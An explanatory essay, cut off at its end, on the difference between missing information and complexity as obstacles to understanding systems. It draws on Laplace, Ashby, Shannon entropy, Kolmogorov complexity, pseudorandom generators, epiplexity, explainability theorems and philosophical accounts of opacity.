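# Why some systems are hard to understand: missing information versus complexity

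## What is the difference between missing information and complexity?

People fail to understand systems for two different reasons. Some facts may be missing because someone keeps them secret, nobody wrote them down, or no instrument can measure them. Or all the facts may be available, but the system is too complex for a person to take in because there are too many facts or each depends on too many others. Disclosure helps against secrecy but does little for a reader who already has more pages than they can read.

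*Missing information* consists of facts about a system that an observer lacks and could not work out from what they know, however long they reasoned. *Complexity* is how many parts a system has and how entangled they are, to the extent that this stops an observer who has the facts from understanding them.

### Laplace's intelligence

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace drew the distinction almost in passing in 1814, at the start of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902, English translation). He imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant. He added that it must also be "sufficiently vast to submit these data to analysis". Nothing would be uncertain to this being, now usually called Laplace's demon, and the future would be as plain to it as the past.

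The demon therefore has two powers, knowing and analysing, and Laplace's own examples show people short of one or the other. Before Halley's comet returned in 1759, astronomers had the law of gravity and records of earlier visits, but they still had to work out how far Jupiter and Saturn had pulled the comet off course. Alexis Clairaut did so, after what Laplace calls "immense calculations", and came within a few weeks of the right date. For a single molecule of air, people lack the information they would need to start calculating. Laplace held that its path is as strictly regulated as a planet's, and that the only difference "comes from our ignorance". *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), a blog post on the passage, takes this ignorance to be Laplace's real subject and the demon to be a straw man, used to explain why human beings need probability.

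In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) describe a demon that knows the true law by which a system changes, knows the system's exact starting state, and can compute its state at any later time arbitrarily fast. A person may lack any of these three abilities, and not knowing the law or the starting state is missing information.

None of this requires the world to be deterministic. *On the origins and foundations of Laplacian determinism* (2014) argues that Laplace based his determinism on general philosophical principles, such as that nothing happens without a cause, and could not have proved it from mechanics. If some events are truly random, the demon can know only the odds, but it still needs both powers to get them right.

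### Two tests and four cases

Two tests help distinguish missing information from complexity. The *reasoner test* keeps the facts the same but replaces the person with a reasoner who has unlimited time, memory and computing power. If the reasoner also fails to understand the system, information is missing. The *facts test* keeps the same person but supplies more facts. If the person now understands the system, missing information was the only obstacle.

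The facts test should count a fact as new only if the person could not have derived it from the material they already had, even with unlimited reasoning ability. Almost anyone would succeed if given the answer or a good summary of that material. But an unlimited reasoner could have derived the summary unaided, so it helps with complexity without adding information in the sense defined above.

| System | Unlimited reasoner, same facts | Same person, more facts | Obstacle |
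|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | succeeds | needs none | neither |
| Simple switch in a sealed box | fails | succeeds | missing information |
| Large program with public code | succeeds | fails | complexity |
| Living brain | fails | fails | both |

Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 possible positions, or 765 if rotations and reflections count as one, but nobody needs to memorise them. A player can beat a competent opponent only by making two threats at once, and a careful opponent can always prevent that, so good players draw. Players can use the same idea to work out where moves they haven't yet tried would lead. For example, replying to a centre opening on an edge square loses to correct play, while replying in a corner holds the draw.

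The sealed box comes from *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the 1956 textbook by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. An engineer may apply any voltage to the input terminals and watch the output terminals, but may not open the lid. Ashby mentions a real case, a secret bomb-sight that had gone wrong. Suppose current passes only when two relays are both switched on. Four trials, one for each combination of relay settings, establish how the box behaves but not how it is wired, because indefinitely many circuits behave this way, as Claude Shannon had shown. Even an unlimited reasoner could not tell from those four results which circuit is inside, but a novice electrician could if the lid were open.

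The Linux kernel is an example of a large program whose code is entirely public. It has tens of millions of lines. Reading thirty million lines at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take nearly three years, and by then the reader would have forgotten most of them. Yet no facts about the code are missing. Someone with unlimited reasoning ability could use the code and a given input to work out the output and the effect of any edit.

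Researchers call the human reader's position *logical uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein on reasoners who know a program and its language but not its output. Standard probability theory doesn't describe such reasoners. An ideal Bayesian, a reasoner whose degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out. It can lack facts, but it never has trouble working out what the facts it has imply. *Logical Induction* (2016) proposes a standard for reasoners with limited powers of deduction, who must form sensible beliefs about a long computation before anyone has finished it. Researchers therefore had to treat missing information and complexity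 separately in the theory of uncertainty, which is some evidence that the distinction is more than verbal.

A living brain is hard to understand for both reasons. Ashby quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's estimate of around ten billion neurons; later counts are nearer 86 billion. No instrument records them all at work in a living person, so even someone with unlimited reasoning ability would have to guess what the unrecorded neurons were doing. A complete recording would still be too complex for a person to understand. The psychologist Karl Lashley, whom Ashby also quotes, held that even the simplest behaviour takes millions of neurons acting together, and that the same neurons are used in thousands of other memories and acts.

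### Understanding and prediction

These tests are about whether the observer *understands* a system, which means grasping why it behaves as it does well enough to explain it and to say what would happen if it were changed. Prediction is different, because the engineer with the sealed box can predict the output for every input but cannot say what would happen if a wire inside came loose. The circuit would go dead if the box holds two contacts in a row, but nothing would change if it holds two such rows side by side.

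Predictions can also fail because information is missing, even when computing power is unlimited. Frigg and colleagues imagine an apprentice demon who can compute anything but has a slightly wrong law for the fish in a pond. Write *r* for the population as a share of the most the pond can hold. The apprentice's law gives next week's value as 4*r*(1 − *r*), so the population grows when fish are few and crashes when they crowd the pond. The true law includes a small correction, and the two laws' predictions for one week ahead never differ by more than 0.005. The researchers took 1,024 starting values consistent with the true one and ran them forward under both laws. After four weeks the two spreads of outcomes still overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they barely overlapped, and the apprentice rated as very likely outcomes that did not happen.

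The pond is about as simple as a system can be, since its law fits on one line, but a tiny piece of missing information ruined the forecast. The apprentice still has the main mechanism right and could explain why the population booms and collapses. Frigg and colleagues remark that models that yield deep physical insight can forecast disastrously. The accuracy of someone's forecast is therefore weak evidence of whether they understand the system.

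### Obstacles for whom?

Missing information and complexity both depend on the observer as well as the system. Laplace illustrated this for missing information with three urns, A, B and C, one full of black balls and two full of white. Someone is about to draw a ball from urn C, and three spectators judge the same draw differently because they know different things. The first knows only the set-up and gives black a chance of one in three. The second also knows that urn A holds white balls and gives black a chance of one in two. The third knows that A and B both hold white balls and is certain the ball will be black.

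Ashby also defined complexity relative to an observer. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* calls a system "very large" only for a particular observer with particular resources, who cannot observe it completely, control it completely, or carry out all the calculations needed to predict it. The sun and the earth together make a small system despite their mass, because astronomers can describe how they move with twelve numbers, whereas a flask of gas was very large for a nineteenth-century physicist. Size also depends on the question being asked, since a family of five has five parts for some purposes and an enormous number of atoms for others.

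Complexity is still a matter of fact. Once someone specifies the observer, the resources and the question, that observer either can or cannot answer the question with those resources. But calling a system "complex" without specifying any of these leaves the claim incomplete.

### How complexity hides facts

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1964 essay *The theory of complex phenomena* that complexity itself causes information to be missing, which would make the two obstacles less independent than they look in the four cases. The philosopher Scott Scheall reconstructs the reasoning in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's method. A precise prediction requires a theory, which lists the circumstances that matter, and data, which give the value of each circumstance at the time. An economy has so many elements, so closely connected, that nobody can collect all the values.

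Hayek's example was Léon Walras's set of equations relating the prices and quantities of all goods in an economy. Someone who had all the data could use the equations to calculate every price. Vilfredo Pareto, who worked on the same theory, thought it "absurd" to suppose that anyone could get all the data. The theory remains "algebraic", as Hayek put it, and supports only predictions of a general pattern. Hayek considered Darwin's theory of natural selection perhaps the best example of such a theory, of great value although nobody can ever fill in the details. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek argued that when phenomena are essentially complex, the aspects anyone can measure are necessarily limited.

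By the reasoner test, Hayek's economy is a case of missing information, because even an unlimited reasoner needs the values. They are missing because the economy is complex. So "collect more data" may be correct advice that an official trying to understand an economy better cannot follow.

The argument applies only to systems that someone must measure piece by piece from outside, and only where the individual pieces matter. It doesn't apply to finding the pressure of a gas, for example, because that doesn't require knowing the position of each molecule. It also doesn't apply to a system that is already a stored record, such as the text of a program, since anyone with access can copy it whole.

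A running program can be hard to understand because of both missing information and complexity. Suppose a payment service runs on several hundred machines, and a database crashes and takes the service down. The engineers have most of the source code, which is several million lines from a dozen suppliers. They don't have the exact order in which thousands of messages arrived in the last second, because nobody logged it. They can add logging and wait for the next crash, but the extra information will add complexity, because they will have millions of log entries to read as well as the code. Many teams in this position stop trying to explain the crash and instead build the service to survive one.

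### A lack of skill or concepts

Laplace noticed that two people with the same data may reach different results, "especially in very complicated questions". Some of that difference comes from training. If someone has never learned to read code, more facts about a ten-line program will not help them understand it. An unlimited reasoner who knew the language would understand it at once, so the case looks like complexity on both tests, even though ten lines are not complex. Distinguishing complexity from a lack of skill requires a further comparison, with a colleague who has the same time and memory but different training. If the colleague succeeds, the novice lacked a skill.

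The source of the difficulty is harder to identify when nobody has the training. Scheall calls Hayek's difficulty about collecting values the "data problem" and finds a separate "theory problem" implied in Hayek's work. A theory may leave out circumstances that matter, or the ways in which they interact, so that even complete data would not yield a full explanation. The missing piece might belong to no existing science. Hayek remarks that someone without access to the code can learn little from statistics on a population of computers, which suggests what such a gap is like. A commentary published with a reprint of *The theory of complex phenomena* adds that the code also gives an investigator a new vocabulary, making it possible to talk about algorithms and not only electrons.

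The computer example is mixed, because the code is also a missing fact. Mixed cases may be typical. An undiscovered law of nature can look like a missing fact or a missing idea, depending on whether anyone could have stated it beforehand. Some philosophers suspect that the study of consciousness is stuck because it lacks an idea.

### Neural networks

A *neural network* is a program that computes its output by combining numbers in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called *weights*, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule to the sum and passes the answer on. In a network that labels photographs, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel and the last produces a score for each label. Programmers write the layout, and *training* sets the weights. The weights usually start out random. A training program runs the network on an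 example, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and no person chose any of them. Someone who can only type questions into such a network can't see the weights, but someone who downloads them has every number that determines what the network does and could check any single multiplication with a pocket calculator.

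## Can the two be separated exactly?

Missing information can be separated from complexity exactly in mathematics. Conditional entropy, a quantity from information theory, is zero when the facts a person holds settle a question and positive when they leave it open, however much work the answer takes. But if some widely believed but unproved assumptions hold, nobody with a realistic computer can always tell which of the two obstacles they face.

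### Conditional entropy

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 as a measure of uncertainty. If a quantity *X* takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

*H*(*X*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(1/*p*(*x*)).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has none. The *conditional entropy* *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty left about *X* once someone knows *Y*, averaged over the values *Y* might take.

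Laplace's example has three urns, one containing only black balls and two containing only white. Uncertainty about which urn holds the black balls has an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Someone then looks into urn A. One time in three they find black balls, and no uncertainty remains. Two times in three they find white balls, which leaves two equally likely urns and one bit of uncertainty. The conditional entropy is the average remaining uncertainty, 0.67 bits, so looking into urn A provides 0.92 bits of information on average.

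The formula for conditional entropy does not include effort. A reasoner with unlimited time and memory can always work out *X* from *Y* if *H*(*X*|*Y*) is zero, but will sometimes fail if it is positive. Conditional entropy therefore quantifies the reasoner test. It applies only to definite questions, so applying it to understanding requires choosing one, such as what a machine would do if a certain wire came loose.

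A *one-time pad* is a cipher that depends entirely on missing information. The sender and receiver share a key in advance, a string of random letters as long as the message, and use it only once. The sender adds each key letter to the matching message letter, counting A as 0 and Z as 25 and going back to A after Z. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts QMWZHB. If the key was QTDZFR, the message was ATTACK. If the key was NIRVUY, it was DEFEND. Every possible six-letter message has a key that would have produced QMWZHB, and all 308,915,776 keys were equally likely. The eavesdropper therefore learns only the length of the message, no matter how fast their computer is.

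Factoring is the opposite case. Suppose someone wants the two primes whose product is 8,633. Every whole number has only one set of prime factors, so 8,633 already determines the answer, 89 and 97. The conditional entropy of the factors given the product is zero, and only the computation remains. Someone who divides 8,633 by each prime in order, starting with 2, reaches 89 on the 24th division.

The entropy stays at zero however long the number is, but the work of factoring it grows enormously. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on this. Its users publish the product of two large primes and keep the primes secret, so anyone who has the public key has enough information to find the private one. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026), an engineer at the AI company Anthropic used its Claude model to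 help factor a 270-digit number, with coordinated computing capacity and no new algorithm.

### Machines tested from outside

Gathering information also takes time, so it is easy to mistake a long investigation for hard reasoning. The mathematician Edward F. Moore worked out the difference in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). Ashby's sealed box of relays always gave the same output for the same input, but Moore considered sealed machines with memory, whose output depends on an internal state that changes with each input.

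Moore proved that no finite series of tests can single out such a machine from all possible machines. Other machines would give the same results on those tests and behave differently later. For example, a lamp that stayed dark through a thousand presses of a button might light up on the next. The tester needs some other knowledge, such as a limit on how many states the machine has. Moore showed that with such a limit, a long enough experiment will establish how the machine behaves, provided it can get from any state to any other.

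Even a simple machine can take a long time to work out by testing. Suppose a combination lock has a code of 20 binary digits and gives no sign until someone enters all 20 correctly. There are 2²⁰ possible codes, so a tester may need 1,048,576 tries, which would take about four months without a break at ten seconds each. The lock's diagram has only 21 states in a row, with each step between them marked with the correct digit, so anyone who sees the diagram can read off the code at once.

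Someone with unlimited reasoning ability who can't see inside the lock would need just as many tries as anyone else. The code has an entropy of 20 bits, and the first failed try reduces it by about a millionth of a bit. The problem is missing information because the tester lacks observations, even though months of tedious tries feel much like dealing with complexity.

Sometimes making an observation destroys evidence. Take a machine with four states, in which a lamp is lit only in state 4. Pressing 0 moves it from state 1 to 4, from 2 to 1, and from 3 to 4. Pressing 1 moves it from 1 to 3, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to 4. The tester finds the lamp dark and wants to know whether the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3. For any two of these states, at least one of the buttons would tell them apart. But either button risks losing the answer, because pressing 0 sends both 1 and 3 to state 4, and pressing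 1 sends both 1 and 2 to state 3. Once two possible starting states have led to the same state, no later test can tell them apart. A tester with two identical machines in the same state could find the answer by pressing 0 on one and 1 on the other.

### The shortest program

Entropy is defined for a probability distribution, but many systems people want to understand exist only once. Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object. The Kolmogorov complexity of *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. Changing the programming language changes *K*(*x*) by at most a fixed amount, whatever *x* is.

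A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very small *K*, because a one-line loop prints it. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a *K* close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than there are strings of that length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chance that a random string has a program at least *c* bits shorter than itself is below 2⁻ᶜ. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits.

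The name "Kolmogorov complexity" is misleading, because *K* measures only the length of the shortest program and ignores how long it takes to run. The first trillion digits of π have a tiny *K* because a short program can print them. The conditional version, *K*(*x*|*y*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when given *y* as input. Given a product of two primes, the program "try every divisor" prints the factors, and the same short program works for every such product. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity of the factors therefore stays below a fixed limit as the products get larger, while the work of finding the factors becomes infeasible. Like conditional entropy, *K* assumes unlimited computing time.

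### Output that only looks random

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random string, the *seed*, into a much longer string that looks random. Finzi and colleagues give the standard definition, in which a generator *G* turns *k* random bits into *n* bits, with *n* larger than *k*. The definition uses tests that run in *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. *G* is pseudorandom if every such test does almost no better than guessing at telling its output from *n* coin tosses, with an advantage that shrinks faster than 1/*k*ᶜ for every *c*. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that *G* is pseudorandom exactly when no polynomial-time program can predict the next bit of its output from the earlier ones noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

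Programmers use such generators all the time. The Jax library, for example, makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. People also use these generators in place of one-time pads. Instead of sharing a pad as long as all their future messages, two people share a 128-bit seed and generate the pad from it. An eavesdropper with a real computer still can't read the messages, but an unlimited reasoner can try all 2¹²⁸ seeds, and only one is likely to turn a message of more than a few lines into readable English.

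Suppose an engineer receives a long stream of bits from a sealed device that contains either a radioactive source, whose decays produce each bit afresh, or a generator with a 128-bit seed. With the radioactive source, the next bit is missing information. With the generator, the next bit follows from what the engineer already has, because a few hundred bits of output are normally enough to determine the seed, and the seed determines all later output. But trying every seed, at a trillion a second, would take about ten billion billion years. The definition rules out any faster test for telling the two devices apart.

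The engineer therefore can't run the reasoner test, although the test has a definite answer. Someone who discloses the seed can quickly convince the engineer that the stream was predictable all along, but a failed search for patterns can't establish that the radioactive source is unpredictable. Such a failure is weak evidence that information is missing, and in cryptography it is no evidence at all, because searches for patterns in a good cipher's output fail too.

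### Entropy for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues built the limits of the observer into the measure itself. They consider programs *P* that assign a probability to every possible value of the data *X* and that run within a time limit *T*. The best program, *P*\*, is the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of further bits someone needs to pin down the data with the program's help. A longer program is worth having only if it saves more bits in the second term than it adds in the first. Finzi and colleagues then give the two parts of the minimum separate names:

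*S*ᴛ(*X*) = |*P*\*| and *H*ᴛ(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)].

*H*ᴛ is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part of the data that still looks random to an observer with this much time. *S*ᴛ is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure the same observer can extract. In a collection of English text, spelling and grammar would go into the program, and each writer's unpredictable choices would go into the remainder.

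Finzi and colleagues proved that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the *n*-bit output of a pseudorandom generator has more than *n* − 2 − *n*ε bits of time-bounded entropy, where ε is the negligible advantage of the best test. The output's epiplexity is close to a small constant. For a million bits from a good generator with a 128-bit seed, the measures are roughly as follows.

| Measure, in bits | A million coin tosses | A million pseudorandom bits |
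|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 1,000,000 | 128 |
| Kolmogorov complexity | about 1,000,000 | 128 plus a short program |
| Time-bounded entropy | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Epiplexity | close to zero | close to zero |

The observer is missing only 128 bits of information about the pseudorandom string. The rest of its apparent randomness comes from the observer's lack of time, so in this case missing information and complexity can be measured separately and exactly.

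The researchers also measured this in an experiment where nothing was hidden. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours, and there are 256 such rules. The researchers trained language models, which are neural networks that predict sequences, to take a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. The starting row and the rule fully determine the answer, so the conditional entropy is zero for every rule. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly. Under rule 30, they never did better than random guessing. Under rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training, and these data had by far the highest epiplexity. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so neither property shows how hard a rule's results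 will be to predict.

The direction of prediction matters too. In Shannon's theory, learning *X* and then *Y* removes as much uncertainty in total as learning *Y* and then *X*. This equality fails for observers with limited time. For example, they can easily predict the product of two primes from the primes, but find it very hard to recover the primes from the product. Finzi and colleagues proved that a gap of this kind must exist if certain functions are hard to reverse. They also saw it with eight steps of rule 30, where a model learned to predict the result from the start as well as possible, but could not predict the start from the result as well as possible.

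AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, was one reason for inventing the new measure. It used no human games, only the rules of chess and a learning procedure, both of which are short to write down. By Shannon's or Kolmogorov's measure, the finished program contains almost no information beyond those rules and that procedure, although it plays better than any person and its weights take up megabytes. Finzi and colleagues take this to show that the older measures assume an observer who could carry out thousands of hours of computation instantly, whereas anyone else could know the rules and procedure without knowing the program they produce.

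Conway's Game of Life shows how limited time can change what there is to learn. On a grid of square cells, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A reasoner with unlimited time who wants to know the grid a million steps from now can apply these rules a million times and needs no other idea. People watching Life notice gliders, small patterns that move diagonally across the grid, and learn how fast they move and what happens when two collide. With a catalogue of such objects, someone can often predict a grid's future without computing every step. But the catalogue is far longer than the rules, and larger grids keep adding objects to it.

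Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that Life fits their formal definition of emergence, in which an observer with less time needs an ever longer description, but they did produce the effect with rule 54. One model had to predict the final row directly, and its epiplexity rose with more computing power as it learned more of the patterns and their collisions. Another could work through the rows in between. Once there was enough computing power for that, it became the better model, and the epiplexity suddenly dropped because it needed only the rule. So a limited observer's concepts may substitute for computation that the observer can't do. That resembles much of what people call understanding, but epiplexity measures only how many bits of structure a program has absorbed, and the program may be one that nobody can read.

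Epiplexity is also hard to measure in practice. Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate it by training neural networks, and another kind of model might find structure that these missed. They also prove that data with high epiplexity exist, but the proof guarantees only that epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is far less than their estimates for ordinary text.

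*Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) applies the measure to investors. It contrasts the measure with rational inattention, an older economic theory in which people can't observe everything and choose what to look at. By contrast, an investor may have seen all the data and still lack the computing power to extract the pattern.

### What nobody has proved

Some problems are fully specified but take too much work to solve. In chess, the rules and the position give a player all the facts. Yet Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that, when chess is extended to boards of any size, every method of finding perfect play takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the board.

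No one has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes may be one. A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If P equals NP, there are no one-way functions, and an observer with polynomial time could distinguish the output of any pseudorandom generator from true randomness. Even if P does not equal NP, one-way functions might not exist, because the problems that are quick to check but not quick to solve might be hard only on rare inputs.

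P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, after AI systems had settled several neighbouring questions. One of these was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the refutation does not establish that P equals NP. However, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95%. It rose to 96% after another result in November, according to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

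That later result is a proved case of complexity with no missing information. The *determinant* of a two-by-two table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* is *ad* − *bc*, and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both are long sums of the same products and differ only in their plus and minus signs. The determinant is quick to compute. Anthropic and OpenAI each proved on the same day that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this doesn't decide P versus NP because ordinary computers can do more with numbers than add and multiply them. He considers P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine".

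Even if one-way functions exist, a particular candidate may turn out not to be one. In late November 2026, people on social media claimed that AI had broken RSA. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported on 1 December that this was false. Four days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. People who trusted those ciphers had misjudged how much work an attacker would need to break them. A properly used one-time pad can't fail this way, because the attacker lacks the information needed to break it, however much work they do.

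### When limited precision becomes missing information

In the fish pond example that Frigg and colleagues described, the forecast failed because the forecaster's law was slightly wrong. Forecasts made with the forecaster's simple rule, *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*), fail just as badly when the rule is exactly right and only the starting value is slightly off. One step multiplies a small error by the size of 4 − 8*x*, which is nearly four when *x* is close to 0 or 1 and less than one when *x* is near 1/2. Over many steps, these factors average out to a doubling per step. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore grows to about 2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.86, after 33 steps, which makes the forecast worthless because *x* always lies between 0 and 1.

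A change of variable shows how the information is lost. If *x* is written as sin²(πθ), with θ between 0 and 1, each step of the rule doubles θ and drops the whole-number part. In binary, doubling a number moves all its digits one place to the left, so every step discards the first digit of θ and brings the next one to the front. Knowing the start to ten decimal places means knowing about 33 binary digits. After 33 steps all of them are gone, and the value of *x* depends on digits that nobody measured, so even an unlimited reasoner could not predict it. Ten more decimal places would allow prediction for 33 more steps.

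The case is different if a textbook gives the starting value as exactly 0.3. The next values are 0.84, 0.5376 and 0.99434496, with twice as many digits each time. A calculator that keeps ten digits has to round at the following step, and some 33 steps later its display will bear no relation to the true value. But no fact was missing, and someone who works to 40 decimal places can get the hundredth value right to several digits with little extra effort. The calculator turned a solvable problem into one with missing information because its small memory forced it to discard digits that its user had.

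We can still know a lot about *x* after the forecast fails. From almost any starting value, it spends about a fifth of a long run below 0.1 and another fifth above 0.9. Finzi and colleagues note that an observer who can't predict a chaotic system's exact state may still learn how often each kind of state occurs.

### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

If a system is too complex to understand, the obvious remedy is a simpler explanation of it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a limit on such explanations. The paper treats an AI model as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function *g* that approximates *f* and is simple enough for people to interpret. A function is simpler the lower its *K*, the length of the shortest program that computes it. By the paper's Complexity Gap Theorem, if *K*(*g*) is less than *K*(*f*) by more than a fixed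 constant, *g* and *f* give different outputs on at least one input.

If *g* is simpler than *f*, meaning *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*), then *g* must differ from *f* on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *K*(*f*) could be no larger than *K*(*g*). That contradicts the assumption that *g* is simpler.

The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only one wrong output. Imagine a program that doubles any number it is given, except that it returns 7 for one number of a thousand digits. The explanation "it doubles the number" leaves out the exceptional number, so it is more than three thousand bits shorter than a full description and wrong for exactly one input. Most people would say that someone who knew this explanation understood the program very well, though the exception might matter if someone planted it deliberately.

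A table of 1,048,576 yes-or-no answers filled in by tossing coins is at the other extreme. A counting argument shows that, almost certainly, every explanation of fewer than 180,000 bits gets more than a quarter of the table wrong. There are too few short programs for any of them to come close. The theorem covers both the doubling program and the coin table, but it doesn't show which one a real model resembles. That depends on how *compressible* the model is, meaning how much shorter a description can be while still keeping what matters.

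Measuring *K*(*f*) would help, but no general method for computing *K* exists. Gregory Chaitin proved a stronger result in 1974, as Finzi and colleagues recount. Every formal system of mathematics has a limit, and no proof within the system can show that a particular string's *K* is above it. For typical choices of machine, the limit is at most a few thousand bits, which is less than a page of text. So nobody will be able to prove that a given large network's *K* is too high for a person to cope with, even if it is.

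Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, cites Rao's theorem and argues for a stronger conclusion about large language models. Cheng reasons that if readable rules could describe everything such a model does, they would amount to an expert system, a kind of program that engineers built from hand-written rules in the 1980s. Because expert systems are much weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such rules exist and that the valuable abilities must be the ones nobody can explain.

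The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. In the first step, the term covers any complete set of rules, but the evidence of weakness comes from the systems people have written. Their failure shows that experts could not state all their knowledge as rules, which is far from showing that no set of rules would work. Rao's theorem doesn't show that either. A simpler explanation must be wrong on some inputs, but those could be inputs nobody cares about, and the explanation could still be right about everything that makes the model useful.

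A deeper problem with applying the theorem to human understanding is that *K* is a poor measure of what people find hard. It measures the length of a program but ignores the time needed to follow it, so a pseudorandom generator with its seed counts as simple even though its output looks like noise. *K* is also a property of the function, not of the network that computes it, so a network with a billion weights that has learned only to add has a very low *K*. AlphaZero's *K* is low too, because its training program, the rules of chess and the random seed together determine the finished player. By Rao's definition, that short description is a perfect explanation, with no errors on any position. But a chess player who had read all of it would still not know why AlphaZero gave up a knight in a particular game.

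## What do philosophers mean by calling a process opaque?

Philosophers generally call a process opaque when people can't know or understand how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. Either missing information or complexity can make a process opaque, so the word doesn't identify which obstacle someone faces. In the computer simulations that started the debate, the main obstacle is complexity. An extreme case would be a correct, public proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an AI system helped to find and that nobody yet understood.

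### Humphreys's definition

In 2004, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called computer simulations opaque because most of their steps "are not open to direct inspection and verification", as Beisbart recounts in *Opacity thought through* (2021). In 2009, Humphreys gave the definition that most later writers start from. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that matter for knowing how the process works. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of these elements.

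San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, points out that ordinary opacity can change with study. A process may be opaque to someone today and transparent to them next year, or more opaque to one person than to another. Study can reduce essential opacity too, but only as far as the person's abilities allow.

The definition covers any lack of relevant knowledge, whatever its cause, so it applies both to an engineer who can't open Ashby's sealed box of relays and to a programmer who has every line of the Linux kernel but still finds it opaque. Humphreys was mainly thinking of cases like the programmer's. He wrote that the computations in most simulations are "so fast and so complex" that no person or group can reproduce or understand them in practice. The philosopher Wendy Parker, whom San Pedro also quotes, says this is "because the steps are too numerous".

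People don't know these steps, but the steps aren't missing information in the strict sense, because a reasoner with unlimited time could work out every one from the program and its starting values. Humphreys defined opacity as a lack of knowledge, but in his main examples that lack is caused by complexity.

Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines "Humphreys opacity" as being unable to follow the steps from a known input to a known, desirable output in time for whoever has to decide. Whether a process is opaque can therefore depend on the deadline. If checking a diagnosis takes a month, the process behind it is opaque to a doctor who must treat the patient today, though perhaps not to a researcher reviewing the case later. Schliesser sets aside whether physical limits cause the opacity or whether following the steps just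 isn't worth doing.

### Which steps matter?

Humphreys didn't explain which elements of a simulation are relevant, and Beisbart argues that this creates a dilemma. His example is HadCM3, a climate model from the UK's Met Office that simulates the atmosphere and the ocean and links the two once per simulated day. In one application, it predicted that average sea level would rise 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100.

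If each relevant element is a large piece of the computation, such as working out the state of the climate at a particular date, scientists can know the results of these pieces from the output they study. The pieces clearly matter, but the simulation isn't opaque to the scientists. If the elements are single additions and multiplications, nobody could know them all, since a 400-year run with half-hour time steps has about seven million steps, each with a great many operations. But it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Humphreys remarked that leaving out details can improve understanding, and scientists often use instruments without knowing much about how they work. If most of the additions are irrelevant, the simulation again isn't opaque by his definition.

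Beisbart rejects defining the relevant elements of a process as the ones a person needs for their own purposes, because the process would then be transparent to anyone who didn't care how it worked.

### Checking every step

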